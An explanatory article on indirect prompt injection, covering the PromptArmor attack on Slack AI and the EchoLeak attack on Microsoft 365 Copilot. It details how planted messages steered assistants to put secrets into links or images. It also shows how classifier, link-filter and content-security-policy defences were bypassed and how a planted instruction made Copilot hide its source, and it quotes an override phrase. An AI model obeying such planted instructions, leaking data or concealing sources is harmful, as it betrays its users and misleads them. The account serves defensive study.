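# Incidents of hijacked language model assistants acting on enterprise and physical systems

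## How text in an email or invitation can take over an assistant

Indirect prompt injection is an attack on software that runs on a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Gemini. The attacker writes instructions into something the software will read for its user, such as an email, a shared document or a calendar invitation, and the software follows them as if the user had given them. The attacker needs no password or direct access to the victim's computer. An assistant is hijacked when it carries out an outsider's instructions with its user's permissions.

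The attack matters because people have given these models access to private data and devices. Slack AI answers questions about a workplace's messages, Microsoft 365 Copilot works across a company's mail and files, and Google's Gemini can read a user's mail and calendar and, in some homes, operate the heating. All three also read text that strangers can write. TechRadar's *This popular AI agent could be hacked by a single email* quotes Menlo's 2026 report on consumer AI, which found that 36% of consumers had given AI agents access to their email, 29% to cloud storage and 27% to calendars.

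### One stream of text

A language model generates text one token (a word or a fragment of one) at a time, predicting each token from all the text it has so far, which is called its context. An assistant's context contains the developer's standing instructions, the user's request, any earlier conversation, and any messages or documents the software has fetched. The software joins these pieces end to end. Microsoft (2025) describes a typical case in which a user asks for a summary of a web page, and the application appends the page's text to the user's instruction before sending both to the model.

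Databases once had a similar weakness, which engineers got around by letting them accept a command separately from the values that go with it. Whatever a customer types into the name field is then treated as a name, even if it looks like a command. Language models have no equivalent way to keep instructions separate from data. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, explains that a model only predicts the next token and has no inherent distinction between the two. He concludes that developers may never be able to rule the attack out as they can with databases. Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, likewise writes that the problem can't be solved once and then left alone.

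Current models receive markers showing whether text came from the developer, the user or an outside source, and are trained to give each source a different level of authority. These labels help, but *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) says they are not a hard security boundary, and there is some direct evidence on why.

In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) wrapped identical passages of web text in different labels and trained small classifiers to tell from a model's internal activity which label a passage carried. They then tested the classifiers on text that sounded like a user's request but was labelled as outside material. If the label had determined how the models represented the text, the classifiers would have put the chance that it came from the user near zero, but in three of the models they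 put it between 79% and 88%. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent send out private data, the attack succeeded in 2% of the cases where the classifiers rated the planted text least likely to be the user's, and in 70% of those where they rated it most likely. Models therefore seem to obey planted commands largely because they sound like commands. Outside researchers cannot run this test on Copilot or Gemini because they lack access to the models' internals.

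### A summary of the day's email

Ana, an invented user, asks her assistant each morning to summarise the day's email. Today she has six ordinary messages and a gardening newsletter with an offer on tulip bulbs. The sender has added a line below the offer, in white text on a white background, asking any AI assistant that summarises the mailbox to end with a recipe for lemon cake.

Ana types her request. The software around the model fetches the seven messages and drops their formatting, so the white letters become ordinary text. It then combines the developer's instructions, Ana's request and the text of the emails into the model's context. The context now contains two requests in plain English, one from Ana and one from the newsletter. The model can follow both, since a summary can end with a recipe, so it writes seven short items and a recipe for lemon cake. Ana is puzzled, because she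 has clicked nothing and has not opened the newsletter.

No component malfunctioned in the usual sense. The mail server delivered a message, the assistant read mail it had permission to read, and the model followed an instruction in its context, as its makers had trained it to do. The same newsletter could have contained a different instruction, such as to leave the bank's message out of the summary or to delete Ana's appointments for tomorrow. The second of these would do harm only if the assistant could delete appointments.

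The newsletter might also have failed, since a model does not obey every injection it reads. Gupta and Tembey (2026) make this distinction in *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*. They ran 2,000 injections against each of two openly available models, after strengthening some of the texts because earlier versions had failed. A model from the Qwen family materially followed 800 of them, and one from the Gemma family followed 569. An attacker can tolerate that many failures because sending another email costs nothing.

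A model that notices an injection does not necessarily resist it. Gupta and Tembey describe an experiment by Dong and colleagues on a smaller Qwen model. It covered 634 turns in which the context contained an injection and a probe of the model's internal state had flagged it. In 47% of those turns, the model explicitly recognised the risk but took no defensive action.

### Retrieval, tools and connectors

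Ana's assistant could read the whole day's mail because there were only seven messages. But a question such as "what did we agree with the printers?" may concern one message among fifty thousand, so the software has to choose which messages to read. It usually does this with retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which searches a store of documents for passages relevant to the question and places them in the model's input before it answers.

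*Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* (2026) sets out the common version. A separate model, the embedding model E, converts every stored item D into a vector, which is a long list of numbers, and converts the user's question q in the same way. The system then scores each item by cosine similarity,

sim(E(q), E(D)) = E(q) · E(D) / (‖E(q)‖ ‖E(D)‖),

which runs from −1 to 1 and is high when the two vectors point in nearly the same direction, as they tend to when the texts share a subject. The K items with the highest scores go into the context, K being a number that the developer sets.

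The formula has no term for who wrote an item, so unless the developer adds a separate check, it scores a stranger's email about the printers the same way as one from Ana's manager. An attacker therefore needs to write about something the victim will probably ask about. The planted message can sit unread for weeks until a question brings it up. PromptArmor's *Data Exfiltration from Slack AI via Indirect Prompt Injection* describes a 2024 case in which a single query drew a user's private note and an attacker's public post into the same context.

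Besides reading text, an assistant can act by calling tools, which are functions that do things such as delete an event or switch on a light. The model writes the function's name and the details it needs, and the surrounding software runs the function and adds the result to the context as more text. A connector gives an assistant access to a particular account, such as a mailbox or a shared drive. Developers used to build each connector separately, but many now use the Model Context Protocol, an open standard led by the AI company Anthropic. Microsoft's *Protecting against indirect prompt injection attacks in MCP* (2025) describes the protocol as a common interface between models and outside data and tools.

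The same connector often gives an attacker both a way to reach the assistant and a way to act through it. A calendar connector, for example, may bring a stranger's invitation into the context and also let the assistant delete events. Tool results can carry injections too, since they also arrive as text. Because the assistant acts through the user's account, its requests to the calendar service or file store are authorized, even when an attacker prompted them. David C applies an older computer security term, "confused deputy", which means a highly privileged component that a less privileged outsider can manipulate. He calls language models inherently confusable and advises designers to assume that an attacker will gain access to any tool the model can use.

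### How a link or an image carries data out

Exfiltration is moving private data to a place the attacker can read. An assistant that can send email can do this by emailing the data to the attacker. Many assistants can only display answers, but researchers have made them leak data too, because a web address can contain data.

When a browser opens a web address, it sends that address to the site, and sites commonly log the addresses they receive. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) points out that the part of an address after the site's name can contain any text, including a document title or a password. An attacker who owns a website can plant an instruction that makes the assistant look up a private item, add it to the end of an address on that site, and include the address in its answer as an innocently worded link. If the user clicks the link, the attacker's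 log will record the private item.

An attack that uses an image instead of a link does not need the victim to click. When a chat window displays an image in an answer, the browser automatically requests it from its address. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot that needed the victim's cooperation when it used a link but not when it used an image. Link previews also remove the need for a click. Messaging apps such as Slack and Telegram fetch previews of links in messages, and PromptArmor warns that this sends the same type of request as a click would, as soon as an AI agent posts its reply.

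Security researchers call such attacks zero-click, meaning that the victim need not open, click or approve anything beyond ordinary use of the assistant. The term is slightly exaggerated, since the victim usually has to ask the assistant something. Ana's lemon cake case counts as zero-click even though she typed a request. If an assistant runs on a schedule or reacts to incoming mail by itself, no request is needed.

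The image route is old for this field. In *OpenAI Begins Tackling ChatGPT Data Leak Vulnerability*, Willison (2023) described OpenAI's first measures against it in ChatGPT in December 2023 and remarked that the product had long been vulnerable to it. Other routes leak less information at a time. Microsoft notes that an attacker who can observe whether the assistant has used a certain tool learns one bit of information each time.

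### Origin, and the difference from a jailbreak

Riley Goodside published examples in which GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, was told to translate a sentence but obeyed it instead. In September 2022, Willison (2022) named the problem "prompt injection" in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* and traced it to developers combining a user's text with their own prompt. He hoped for an interface that would take instructions and data separately, but in April 2023 he added a note to the post saying that this looked extremely difficult, if not impossible, with the language model architecture of the time.

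In those examples the person at the keyboard was the attacker. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, introduced the idea of indirect prompt injection, in which the attacker is outside the conversation. Their mock assistant, built on OpenAI's models, could search the web, read and send email, look up contacts in an address book and store notes, all using prepared content. One planted email made the assistant read the address book and forward the email to the contacts, like a computer worm. In another test the assistant saved part of the injection to its notes, and the injection took effect again in a new session when the user asked about the last conversation.

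Greshake and colleagues also tested a live product, Microsoft's Bing Chat, by hiding instructions in the invisible comments of a web page that the chatbot could read in a browser sidebar. The instructions told it to find out the user's name without raising suspicion but didn't say how. Bing Chat made small talk about the user's job, then asked whether he wrote under his real name. They also noticed that text Bing's filters would block in the chat window got through when it came from a web page. Their evidence consists of worked demonstrations, with no success rates, and one attack, on a code-completion tool, was much less effective inside larger programs. Still, their mock assistant had roughly the same tools that office assistants have now.

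People often confuse indirect prompt injection, in which the user is the victim, with jailbreaking. In a jailbreak the user is the attacker and tries to get past the model's safety rules, for example to obtain text that it would normally refuse to write. Microsoft calls a user's own attack UPIA and one that crosses over from outside content XPIA. Its XPIA classifier is a filter for detecting injections in content that Copilot reads.

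Prompt injection and jailbreaking can occur together. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) treats the jailbreak as a possible second step, which an attacker needs only if the planted text contains a request the model would otherwise refuse. Attackers rarely need this step against office assistants. Opening a file or cancelling a meeting is appropriate when the user asks for it, so training a model to refuse harmful requests does little to prevent these attacks. The request is wrong only because it came from an attacker, and the model can't reliably tell who made it.

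### Three meanings of "incident"

Reports of incidents in this field mix three kinds of event. The most common is a demonstration on a live product, in which researchers attack an assistant that people use, but with accounts and secrets set up for the purpose. They usually tell the vendor before they publish. PromptArmor's work on Slack AI was a demonstration of this kind. A demonstration proves that the product could take the harmful action in the version customers had that day. It has no victim, and it gives little indication of how often the attack would work on strangers.

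Some demonstrations lead to an entry in the public catalogue of software flaws, where each vulnerability has an identifier called a CVE. Its severity is scored from 0 to 10 on the CVSS scale, and a flaw can score high even if no one has exploited it. The EchoLeak attack on Copilot received the identifier CVE-2025-32711, but Reddy and Gujral report that Microsoft had no evidence that anyone had used it against a customer. Vendors also differ over what counts as a vulnerability. Microsoft counts an injection only if it affects security, such as by leaking data or causing actions the user did not intend, so the lemon cake example would not qualify.

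Attacks on real people are the rarest kind in the public record, though there were some by late 2026. Microsoft found 31 companies hiding instructions behind "Summarize with AI" buttons. The instructions told the reader's assistant to remember the company as a trusted source or to recommend it first. This is closer to underhand marketing than to theft, but the targets were ordinary users. In April 2026, Google examined how widely malicious actors were using the technique on the public web. According to SecurityWeek, its analysts searched a large archive of web pages for known injection patterns and used Gemini and human reviewers to discard false alarms. They found pranks, attempts to keep AI agents away, efforts to influence search results, and some malicious attempts. Slashdot's *Google Studies Prompt Injection Attacks Against AI Agents Browsing the Web* quotes Google's view that most came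 from individual site owners who seemed to be experimenting or joking. The search covered only public pages, so it could not detect injections sent to private mailboxes.

In October 2026, Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* reported on a phishing campaign analysed by the security firm Barracuda. The emails contained a password-protected attachment for the recipient and hidden instructions for the recipient's assistant. If the recipient overlooked the email, the hidden instructions could make the assistant describe it as legitimate or urgent in its summary. Barracuda did not say how widespread the campaign was.

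## Slack AI and the private channel (August 2024)

Slack is a messaging service for companies, and each company's workspace is divided into channels. Any member can read a public channel, but only invited members can read a private one. Slack AI, a paid add-on, answered members' questions using the workspace's messages. In August 2024 the security firm PromptArmor showed that someone with an ordinary account could use it to get a secret out of a private channel he could not open. This is one of the two earliest attacks on enterprise tools, as classed by Brodt and colleagues, among the 36 studies and incidents they analysed. The other, from the same month, targeted Microsoft 365 Copilot.

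### A planted message and a false error

In the demonstration, a developer had saved an API key in a private channel with no other members. An API key is a string of characters, much like a password, that lets a program use an online service. The attacker, who had an account in the same workspace, created a public channel, added nobody to it, and posted one message.

The message began with the name of the service and the words "API key", so that Slack AI would retrieve the message when a user asked about that key. PromptRiskDB, a public database of attacks on AI systems, lists this opening separately from the instruction that followed.

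The attacker instructed the assistant to answer with a notice that the message had failed to load and a link inviting the user to log in again. The link led to the attacker's website, and its address contained a placeholder word that the assistant was to replace with the other key available to it. The attacker used a placeholder because he had no access to the key.

Later the developer asked Slack AI for the key, and its search retrieved both the developer's note and the attacker's post. The model followed the instructions in the post and showed the developer an error message with a link to "reauthenticate". Clicking the link would send the key to the attacker.

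The injection looked like an entry for what the developer had asked about. It contained none of the phrases, such as "ignore your previous instructions", that many early injections used, so a filter searching for them would have missed it.

PromptArmor added that the attack could expose secrets other than API keys, and that the attacker need not know what people have stored. The developer's question had also brought up other messages about API keys. PromptArmor took this as a sign that a less specific injection might work on secrets the attacker couldn't name, but did not demonstrate it. In the published example, the attacker named the right service, so he had at least guessed what a colleague would ask about, though he could make many guesses. Willison called the key "just an illustrative example" and thought the bigger risk was that attackers had many opportunities to plant injections.

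### Why Slack AI read a channel the user had never joined

Slack's ordinary search covers every public channel in a workspace, including channels the user has never joined. This lets someone in sales find an answer that an engineer wrote for a colleague last year. Slack AI searched the same material, and Slack presented this as a privacy guarantee, saying the assistant would never show anything that regular search would not.

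The attack did not break that guarantee, which covered only who could read a message. The developer was allowed to read both messages, and Slack AI never showed the attacker anything from the private channel. The attack depended on who could write messages. *SecAlign* (Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2024) points out that any user could create a public channel, so any member could post text that every colleague's assistant could read, possibly alongside that colleague's private notes.

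Slack also assured customers that the language model ran on servers Slack controlled, so their data never left Slack. This was true of the model's processing, but the key would have left through the developer's browser.

Using a public channel with one member also made the attacker's message less likely to be noticed. Colleagues might have spotted an odd message in a busy channel, but this one appeared to other people only if they searched for it. PromptArmor said that large workspaces have so many public channels that staff can't keep track even of the ones they belong to. SC Media noted that posting in public still carried a greater risk of detection, since anyone in the workspace could have opened the channel.

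### The missing citation

Slack AI's answers included citations that linked to the messages it had used. On its security page, Slack presented these as a check against misleading answers, because a user could select a citation and jump to the original message.

In the demonstration, the false error message had one citation, which pointed to the developer's own private channel. A developer who followed it would have found the real note containing the key, which would have made the answer look more trustworthy. The answer did not cite the attacker's message, although that message had determined nearly every word of it, and the message did not appear on the first page of the search results.

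An investigator would have had little else to work from. Slack AI's search answers disappeared when the user closed them or moved to another page, and Slack did not store them on devices or servers. The planted message stayed in the workspace unless the attacker deleted it, but an investigator would have had to know what to look for to find it.

Slack AI omitted the citation to the attacker's channel in one of PromptArmor's two demonstrations and included it in the other. PromptArmor concluded that the behaviour was "fairly stochastic", meaning that it varied by chance. Two examples are too few to show how often the citation was missing, but they show that users could not rely on citations to list every message that had shaped an answer.

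### What the attack required

The attacker needed an account in the victim's workspace, so the attack was open only to employees, other people the company had let in, and anyone who had stolen a member's login. PromptArmor treated this as a minor restriction. It listed Disney, Uber, EA and Twitter as companies that had already suffered leaks through Slack, and argued that an insider could now steal a secret without access to the channel that held it.

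The victim also had to help unknowingly by putting the secret in Slack, asking the assistant about it while the planted message was there, and clicking the link. Requests to log in again are common enough in office software to seem harmless, but hovering over the link would have revealed an unfamiliar address. PromptArmor's later *Data Exfil from Agents in Messaging Apps* covers link previews that can make a click unnecessary, but it concerns separate AI agents that people reach through Slack or Telegram, not Slack AI itself.

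The attacker could wait for these conditions. Brodt and colleagues count the case as persistence because the message remained in the workspace until Slack AI retrieved it to answer a question. None of the three 2023 cases in their collection involved persistence.

PromptArmor wrote that Slack AI had a "high likelihood" of following a malicious instruction, but it published no success rate, and its evidence was screenshots of successful attacks.

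### The phishing variant

PromptArmor's other demonstration did not need a secret. The attacker again posted in a public channel where he was the only member, but this time mentioned a particular person, such as the victim's manager. When the victim asked Slack AI to summarise that person's messages for the day, the answer contained a link to the attacker's website, again with an invitation to reauthenticate.

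When the victim asked for messages from the manager, Slack AI used the attacker's post, which only mentioned the manager's name. An attacker could use this to target a specific person, for example by naming an executive's direct report in a post and waiting for the executive to ask about that employee.

Here a click alone would not give the attacker a password. As in any phishing attack, the attacker would still need a convincing login page, and the victim would have to enter the password there. Slack AI made the link more credible, because it appeared in an answer the victim had requested from a tool the employer had provided. The attacker also never had to contact the victim.

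### Files and connected drives

Slack AI read only messages until 14 August 2024. From that day, according to Slack's help page, search answers would also draw on most types of file uploaded to Slack, excluding images and spreadsheets. The feature was on by default, though owners and administrators could restrict it. PromptArmor described the change as also covering connected drives such as Google Drive.

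PromptArmor thought this meant an attacker no longer needed an account. An outsider could hide an instruction in a PDF, for example in white text, and wait for an employee to download the file and upload it to Slack. The attack would then run as before, and the victim would still have to click.

PromptArmor had finished its tests before the change, so it never tried hiding an injection in a file. It called the scenario "highly likely" to work and advised administrators to stop Slack AI from reading documents until Slack had fixed the problem. The prediction was reasonable, since there is no obvious reason why a model that follows an instruction in a message would ignore the same words in a document. But the attack would also have depended on how Slack extracted text from files and how highly its search ranked them, and nobody outside Slack had tested either. SC Media asked Salesforce, Slack's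 owner, about injections in files, but Salesforce did not answer the question.

### The dispute over disclosure

PromptArmor reported the problem to Slack on 14 August, the day the file feature launched. Slack asked for more information the next day. PromptArmor sent more videos and screenshots and said it intended to publish, citing the new feature and the severity of the flaw. Slack asked another question on 16 August, and PromptArmor answered it that day.

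On 19 August Slack replied that it had reviewed the report and found the evidence insufficient. Referring to PromptArmor's first video, Slack wrote that the information the user had asked for was in a public test channel, "as shown in the reference". Slack said that all members of a workspace could search and view public channels whether or not they had joined them, and that this was "intended behavior".

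Slack's reply is reasonable as an answer about access to messages. If the assistant gives a user information that is already public within the company, it reveals no secret. Slack seems to have checked whether its assistant had shown someone a message they had no right to see. The assistant had not, but PromptArmor's complaint was that it had followed instructions in one of the messages.

Slack's reliance on the citation may have added to the confusion. In the phishing demonstration, the citation pointed to the attacker's public channel because the injection was there. A reviewer who saw a similar citation could mistake the attacker's channel for the place where the secret had been. PromptArmor's post quotes Slack's point about the first video without answering it, so that video may also have shown information that really was public. In the published demonstration, though, the key was in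 a private channel and the citation pointed to that channel.

PromptArmor published on 20 August, six days after its first report, so that customers could turn off the relevant settings. It praised Slack's security team for responding promptly and suggested that the whole industry would need time to understand prompt injection. Willison was blunter, writing the same day that Slack's reply indicated the company did not yet understand "the nature and severity of this problem".

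### Slack's patch and statement

Slack quickly changed course. In a statement dated 21 August, Slack (2024) wrote that it had investigated the scenario and deployed a patch on 20 August, the day PromptArmor published its findings. Slack said that "under very limited and specific circumstances", someone malicious with an account in the same workspace could "phish users for certain data", and that it had "no evidence at this time of unauthorized access to customer data". The statement mentioned a security researcher's blog post of 20 August but did not name PromptArmor. SC Media could not get Slack to confirm directly that the patch addressed the same issue, though the matching dates and description leave little doubt that it did.

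The word "phish" fits PromptArmor's second demonstration better than its first. Phishing usually means getting people to hand over information themselves, but in the first demonstration the assistant had already put the API key into the link.

ITPro's *Hackers could dupe Slack's AI features to expose private channel messages* includes a longer statement, in which Slack said it had no indication of unauthorized access "based on currently available information" and promised to notify affected parties if it found any. Both statements came very soon after publication, and the attack would have left few traces, so they are good evidence that Slack knew of no victims but weaker evidence that there were none. Public accounts of the case report no victims. The OECD's *Slack AI Vulnerability Exposes Private Channel Data*, an AI-generated entry in its incident monitor, treats the case as a plausible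 future harm, and PromptRiskDB lists it as an exercise with no CVE.

Slack did not explain what the patch changed. Two months later, Chen and colleagues wrote that the attack had been shown to work in the "current" Slack AI, but they cited PromptArmor's demonstration, which predated the patch.

By 2026 Slack listed several safeguards on its security page, including "context engineering" to reduce the risk of prompt injection and a filter on web addresses to prevent phishing. Such a filter could block the final step of both demonstrations even if the model followed the planted message. Slack has not published how well its filter works or whether it dates from the 2024 patch. On the same page, Slack now says only that responses "may include" citations.

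The search is still as broad as it was. Slack's *Using the Real-time Search API*, its 2026 guide for companies that build their own AI apps on Slack's data, says an app can search a workspace's public channels on behalf of any member. The app can also search private channels and direct messages if an administrator and the user both consent. With that consent, the app can again put the user's private notes and any colleague's public posts into one context, and whether a planted message then succeeds depends partly on the safeguards the app's developer has built.

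## EchoLeak: one email that made Microsoft 365 Copilot leak data (2025)

In June 2025 the security firm Aim Security published EchoLeak, an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot. Unlike the attack on Slack AI, it required no account in the victim's workspace and no click from the victim. An outsider sent an employee one email. If the employee later asked Copilot about a subject the email seemed to cover, Copilot could write private data into the address of an image, and the employee's browser would send that address out while displaying the answer.

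In *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, Itay Ravia (2025) of Aim's research team, Aim Labs, gives the first-hand account of how the email got past an injection filter, a link filter and the browser's list of permitted sites. Reddy and Gujral later studied the case from public reports and did not reproduce the attack. The evidence that it worked is therefore Aim's report and Microsoft's decision to register a critical vulnerability and fix it. That is good evidence, since a vendor has little reason to confirm a flaw that does not exist, but Ravia gave no success rate.

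### What Copilot could read, and who could write to it

Copilot finds material for its answers through Microsoft Graph, the common interface to the data in a company's Microsoft 365 accounts. Ravia lists Copilot's sources as the user's mailbox, OneDrive storage, Office files, internal SharePoint sites and Teams chat history. Microsoft limits Copilot to emails, chats and documents that the user already has permission to open.

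As at Slack, this rule restricts who can read but not who can write. Only employees could query Copilot, but anyone could email an employee and reach a mailbox that Copilot searched. Reddy and Gujral describe an attacker who has no inside access and cannot query Copilot. The attacker's email contains only text, with no malware for a spam filter to catch, and the victim uses Copilot at least occasionally. Many companies met those conditions, since more than 10,000 businesses had adopted Copilot by mid-2024.

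Aim gave conflicting answers on whether companies could have protected themselves. Ravia wrote that, to the best of the team's knowledge, no administrator's setting or user behaviour could have prevented the attack. On its question-and-answer page, Aim said that organisations could configure Copilot to ignore external emails, and blamed the default configuration for the exposure. The second answer is more specific and probably more reliable. Still, few companies would have wanted that setting, because it would stop Copilot from helping with emails from customers and suppliers.

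### Making one email match many questions

The email did nothing until Copilot retrieved it, and Copilot could instead retrieve anything else the employee could read. According to a review of EchoLeak by Zenity Labs, another security firm's research team, Aim first wrote an email that Copilot retrieved when someone asked about the latest earnings report. Aim then extended the attack to other questions.

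Ravia explains the extension by assuming that Copilot ranks text by vector similarity, as in the common version of RAG. Microsoft has not published how Copilot's search works, so this is a simplification. On that assumption, an email with a single vector matches only questions close to its one subject. But retrieval software often cuts a long text into passages and gives each its own vector, and one matching passage is enough to bring the attacker's words into the context. For an email cut into passages D₁ to Dₙ, the score that counts is the best one,

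max over i of sim(E(q), E(Dᵢ)),

so every passage on a new subject gives the attacker another chance.

The figures in this table are invented. The second column gives the score a passage needs to displace the company's own documents.

| Employee's question | Score needed | Short email about onboarding | Best passage in a long email |
|---|---|---|---|
| How do we onboard new staff? | 0.82 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
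| How much parental leave do I get? | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.86 |
| How do I claim expenses? | 0.84 | 0.72 | 0.88 |

The short email enters the context for one question and the long email for all three. The long email's advantage grows as the employee asks more questions. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a long email has 20 passages, each matching a different 1% of the employee's questions, so that the email matches 20% of them. Over five unrelated questions, its chance of matching at least once is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%, compared with 1 − 0.99⁵, or about 5%, for an email with a single passage.

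Aim called this technique RAG spraying. An attacker could use many emails or one long one, and Aim chose the long one. The team also considered scattering passages more subtly, by replacing an "a" with "@" or adding random characters. A language model can still interpret the altered sentence, but an embedding model may place it far from the original. Aim tested this on OpenAI's embedding model text-embedding-ada-002 and found that the cosine similarity between a text and its altered copy, on a scale from −1 to 1, could fall to 0.7. The same model gave a higher score to two phrases with almost nothing in common, "Greeting card messages" and "Exploring philosophy of science". An attacker could therefore repeat one instruction in many spellings, and a search engine might treat the copies as texts on unrelated subjects.

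The 0.7 is the low end of what Aim observed, and it comes from a model that Copilot may not use. Aim did not know Copilot's embedding model and so could not work out where it would place altered copies, so it switched to a simpler method. It divided the email into sections, presented each as the complete guide to an office subject, such as onboarding, HR questions or leave of absence, and put the same instructions in every section. Ravia reports that this made Copilot retrieve the email for various topics, but does not report how often. Employees almost anywhere might ask about these subjects, so the attacker did not need to know anything about the company.

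### The classifier and an email addressed to a person

Microsoft's XPIA classifier was supposed to catch injections before they reached the model. Aim got past it by writing the email as though its instructions were for the employee, without mentioning Copilot, assistants or AI.

The classifier could work only if an instruction meant for a machine looked different from one meant for a person. Early injections often did, and Reddy and Gujral suggest that the filter would have flagged a line telling Copilot by name to ignore its previous instructions. But office mail is largely people telling each other to do things, so a filter strict enough to stop Aim's email on its wording alone might also stop a manager's request for the sales figures by Friday. Developers train such classifiers on examples, and Ravia points out that good collections of real injections are scarce, while injections can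 vary widely in topic, tone and language. He thought detecting such an email was inherently difficult, though not impossible.

Ravia does not explain why Copilot obeyed a request addressed to someone else. A likely reason is that models give weight to text that sounds like a user's command, as Ye and colleagues found. "Find the following and put it here" reads the same whether the writer is addressing an employee or the employee is addressing Copilot.

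### Link redaction and the other way to write a link

Once Copilot was following the email, the attacker needed a way to get data out. Aim's email told the reader to pick the most sensitive information available and attach it to a web address on the attacker's site. Unlike the Slack attacker, who had named the service whose key he wanted, Aim left the choice of secret to the model.

The model could leak only what was in its context: the conversation so far, the documents Copilot had retrieved for the current question, and a few preloaded details such as the user's and company's names. A question about parental leave might therefore expose little, but if the attacker wrote the email to match questions about earnings, Copilot would retrieve it along with the real figures.

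Microsoft had anticipated leaks through links, so Copilot filtered out links to outside sites before showing its answers to the user. It left links to internal pages in place. Copilot writes its answers in Markdown, a plain-text notation that the chat window converts into formatted text, including links. A Markdown link usually has the address directly after the words to display, and the filter searched for that pattern. Markdown also allows reference-style links, in which a short label follows the words and the address appears on a separate line. The filter missed those, but the chat window still turned them into working links. Ravia found several variants that got through.

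The filter and the chat window parsed the same text by different rules, and the filter's rules were incomplete. Willison (2025) credited Microsoft with limiting links to approved internal targets, but wrote that it had forgotten the lesser-known format. This was an ordinary programming oversight that engineers know how to correct, and unlike the classifier's failure, it had little to do with language models.

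With the classifier and the link filter out of the way, Aim had a complete attack that needed one click.

### Images, and a Microsoft service that fetched outside addresses

Aim replaced the link with an image, which a browser requests automatically, so that the user would not have to click. Copilot's filter also covered images, but it missed those written in reference-style notation, as it had with links. The image reached the chat window, but the browser blocked it from loading.

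The obstacle was a content security policy, a list of the sites from which a page may load images and other material. The browser enforces the list whatever the model writes, so no wording in an email can bypass it. Copilot's list did not include the attacker's server. It had about thirty entries, several of which covered every site under a domain, including all of SharePoint and Teams.

But a content security policy controls only which sites the browser contacts, so data can still leak if an approved site forwards requests elsewhere. Aim's researchers therefore searched the approved sites for one that did. Ravia writes that a simple redirect would not work because a browser expecting an image would not follow it, so the approved site had to fetch the outside address itself.

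They found such a function in SharePoint, which could fetch material from another address to embed it in a page. An attacker could set up a SharePoint site with an address under an approved domain. This worked only if the victim had accepted an invitation to the site, and few people would accept one to a site they had never heard of. The researchers then found a Teams service that fetched any address it received and needed no invitation. The employee's browser requested an image from Teams, and Teams contacted the attacker's server using an address that contained the private data.

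Willison calls the Teams address an open redirect, meaning that it sends the browser on to another site, while Ravia describes a fetch by Microsoft's server. The difference matters for detecting the attack. A redirect would make the employee's computer contact the attacker's site, which network monitoring might detect, but with a server fetch the computer contacts only Microsoft.

Microsoft had used a much shorter list elsewhere. In Embrace The Red's *Bing Chat*, the security researcher Johann Rehberger described an attack in which text on a web page made Bing Chat leak data through an image. He reported it to Microsoft in April 2023, and by mid-June it had stopped working. He thought this was at least partly because of a new content security policy that allowed images from four Bing addresses. Copilot's list may have been longer because it had to display material from a whole suite of office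 products. But Microsoft had to check each added service for functions that fetch addresses on request.

Aim also hid the email's role in Copilot's answer. Citing compliance reasons, Aim instructed the "recipient" never to mention the message, and Copilot left it out of its sources. A citation was also missing in PromptArmor's tests of Slack AI, but apparently by chance. Reddy and Gujral suggest that an employee would have noticed nothing unusual except perhaps a broken image.

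The attack required the model to select a secret, build a web address containing it, use an uncommon notation and avoid mentioning the source. Ravia observes that it was crucial to the attack that GPT-4, the OpenAI model behind Copilot, could follow complex instructions.

### "LLM scope violation"

Ravia considers the step he proposes calling an "LLM scope violation" more important than the bypassed filters. In this step, instructions from an untrusted source make the model use trusted data in its context without the user's explicit consent. Aim's email came from outside the company but directed what Copilot did with the company's information.

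Ravia compares this to the misuse of a suid program on a Unix computer. A suid program runs with its owner's rights, often the administrator's, no matter who starts it. Users need such programs for tasks like changing a password, which requires writing to a file they cannot edit directly. If a suid program is carelessly written, a low-privilege program can use it to access otherwise restricted files. In this comparison, the email is the low-privilege program and the language model is the suid program.

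The comparison with a suid program is a concrete case of the "confused deputy" that David C describes. It fits well, though it is slightly too favorable to Copilot. Unlike a language model, a suid program normally does one fixed job and can find out from the operating system which user started it.

Ravia wants a new term because of how software security dealt with buffer overflows, in which a program writes past the end of the memory reserved for some data. Engineers gave a separate name to overflows in one part of memory, the stack, and developed a specific defence against them. This defence, the stack canary, is a known value placed in memory that the program checks for changes. Ravia hopes that a precise name for EchoLeak's central step will lead to an equally specific defence.

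Willison objected that the pattern was not new and did not need its own term, because it came from prompt injection's original weakness. Greshake and colleagues had shown the same pattern with their mock assistant in 2023, which supports his first point.

The term "scope violation" is useful in practice because it can shift a defender's attention from an email's wording to whether an outsider's message is steering the use of internal data. But plenty of legitimate work also fits that description. For example, a customer asks for a delivery date, and an employee has Copilot draft a reply from the internal schedule. The definition allows this if the user explicitly consents, but it is hard to decide what a user consents to with a short request such as "answer this for me". Aim also had a commercial interest in the term, since it was offering a product to guard against scope violations.

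### From discovery to publication

Aim found the attack in January 2025 and reported it to Microsoft's Security Response Center. Aim's co-founder Adir Gruss said in Goldman's *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked* (2025) that he and his colleagues had spent about three months reverse engineering Copilot to look for such a weakness. Microsoft tried to fix the flaw in April but found related security issues in May. It completed the repair on its own servers that month, so customers had nothing to install. Aim and Microsoft publicly disclosed the flaw on 11 June.

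Gruss called the five months "on the (very) high side" for a flaw of this kind. He attributed part of the delay to the flaw's novelty, because it took time to bring in the right teams at Microsoft and explain the problem to them. Aim kept the attack secret until the fix was complete, whereas PromptArmor had published its Slack findings after six days. Keeping it secret withheld the method from attackers, but it also left customers unaware for several months that an outsider's email could make Copilot leak their data.

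Microsoft did not publish a detailed account of the fix. Reddy and Gujral report that Copilot began stripping reference-style links and embedded images from incoming external content, and that Microsoft reportedly added options to restrict the use of external messages. These changes would block the route Aim used, but researchers found other leaks from Copilot in 2026.

### Two severity scores and no known victims

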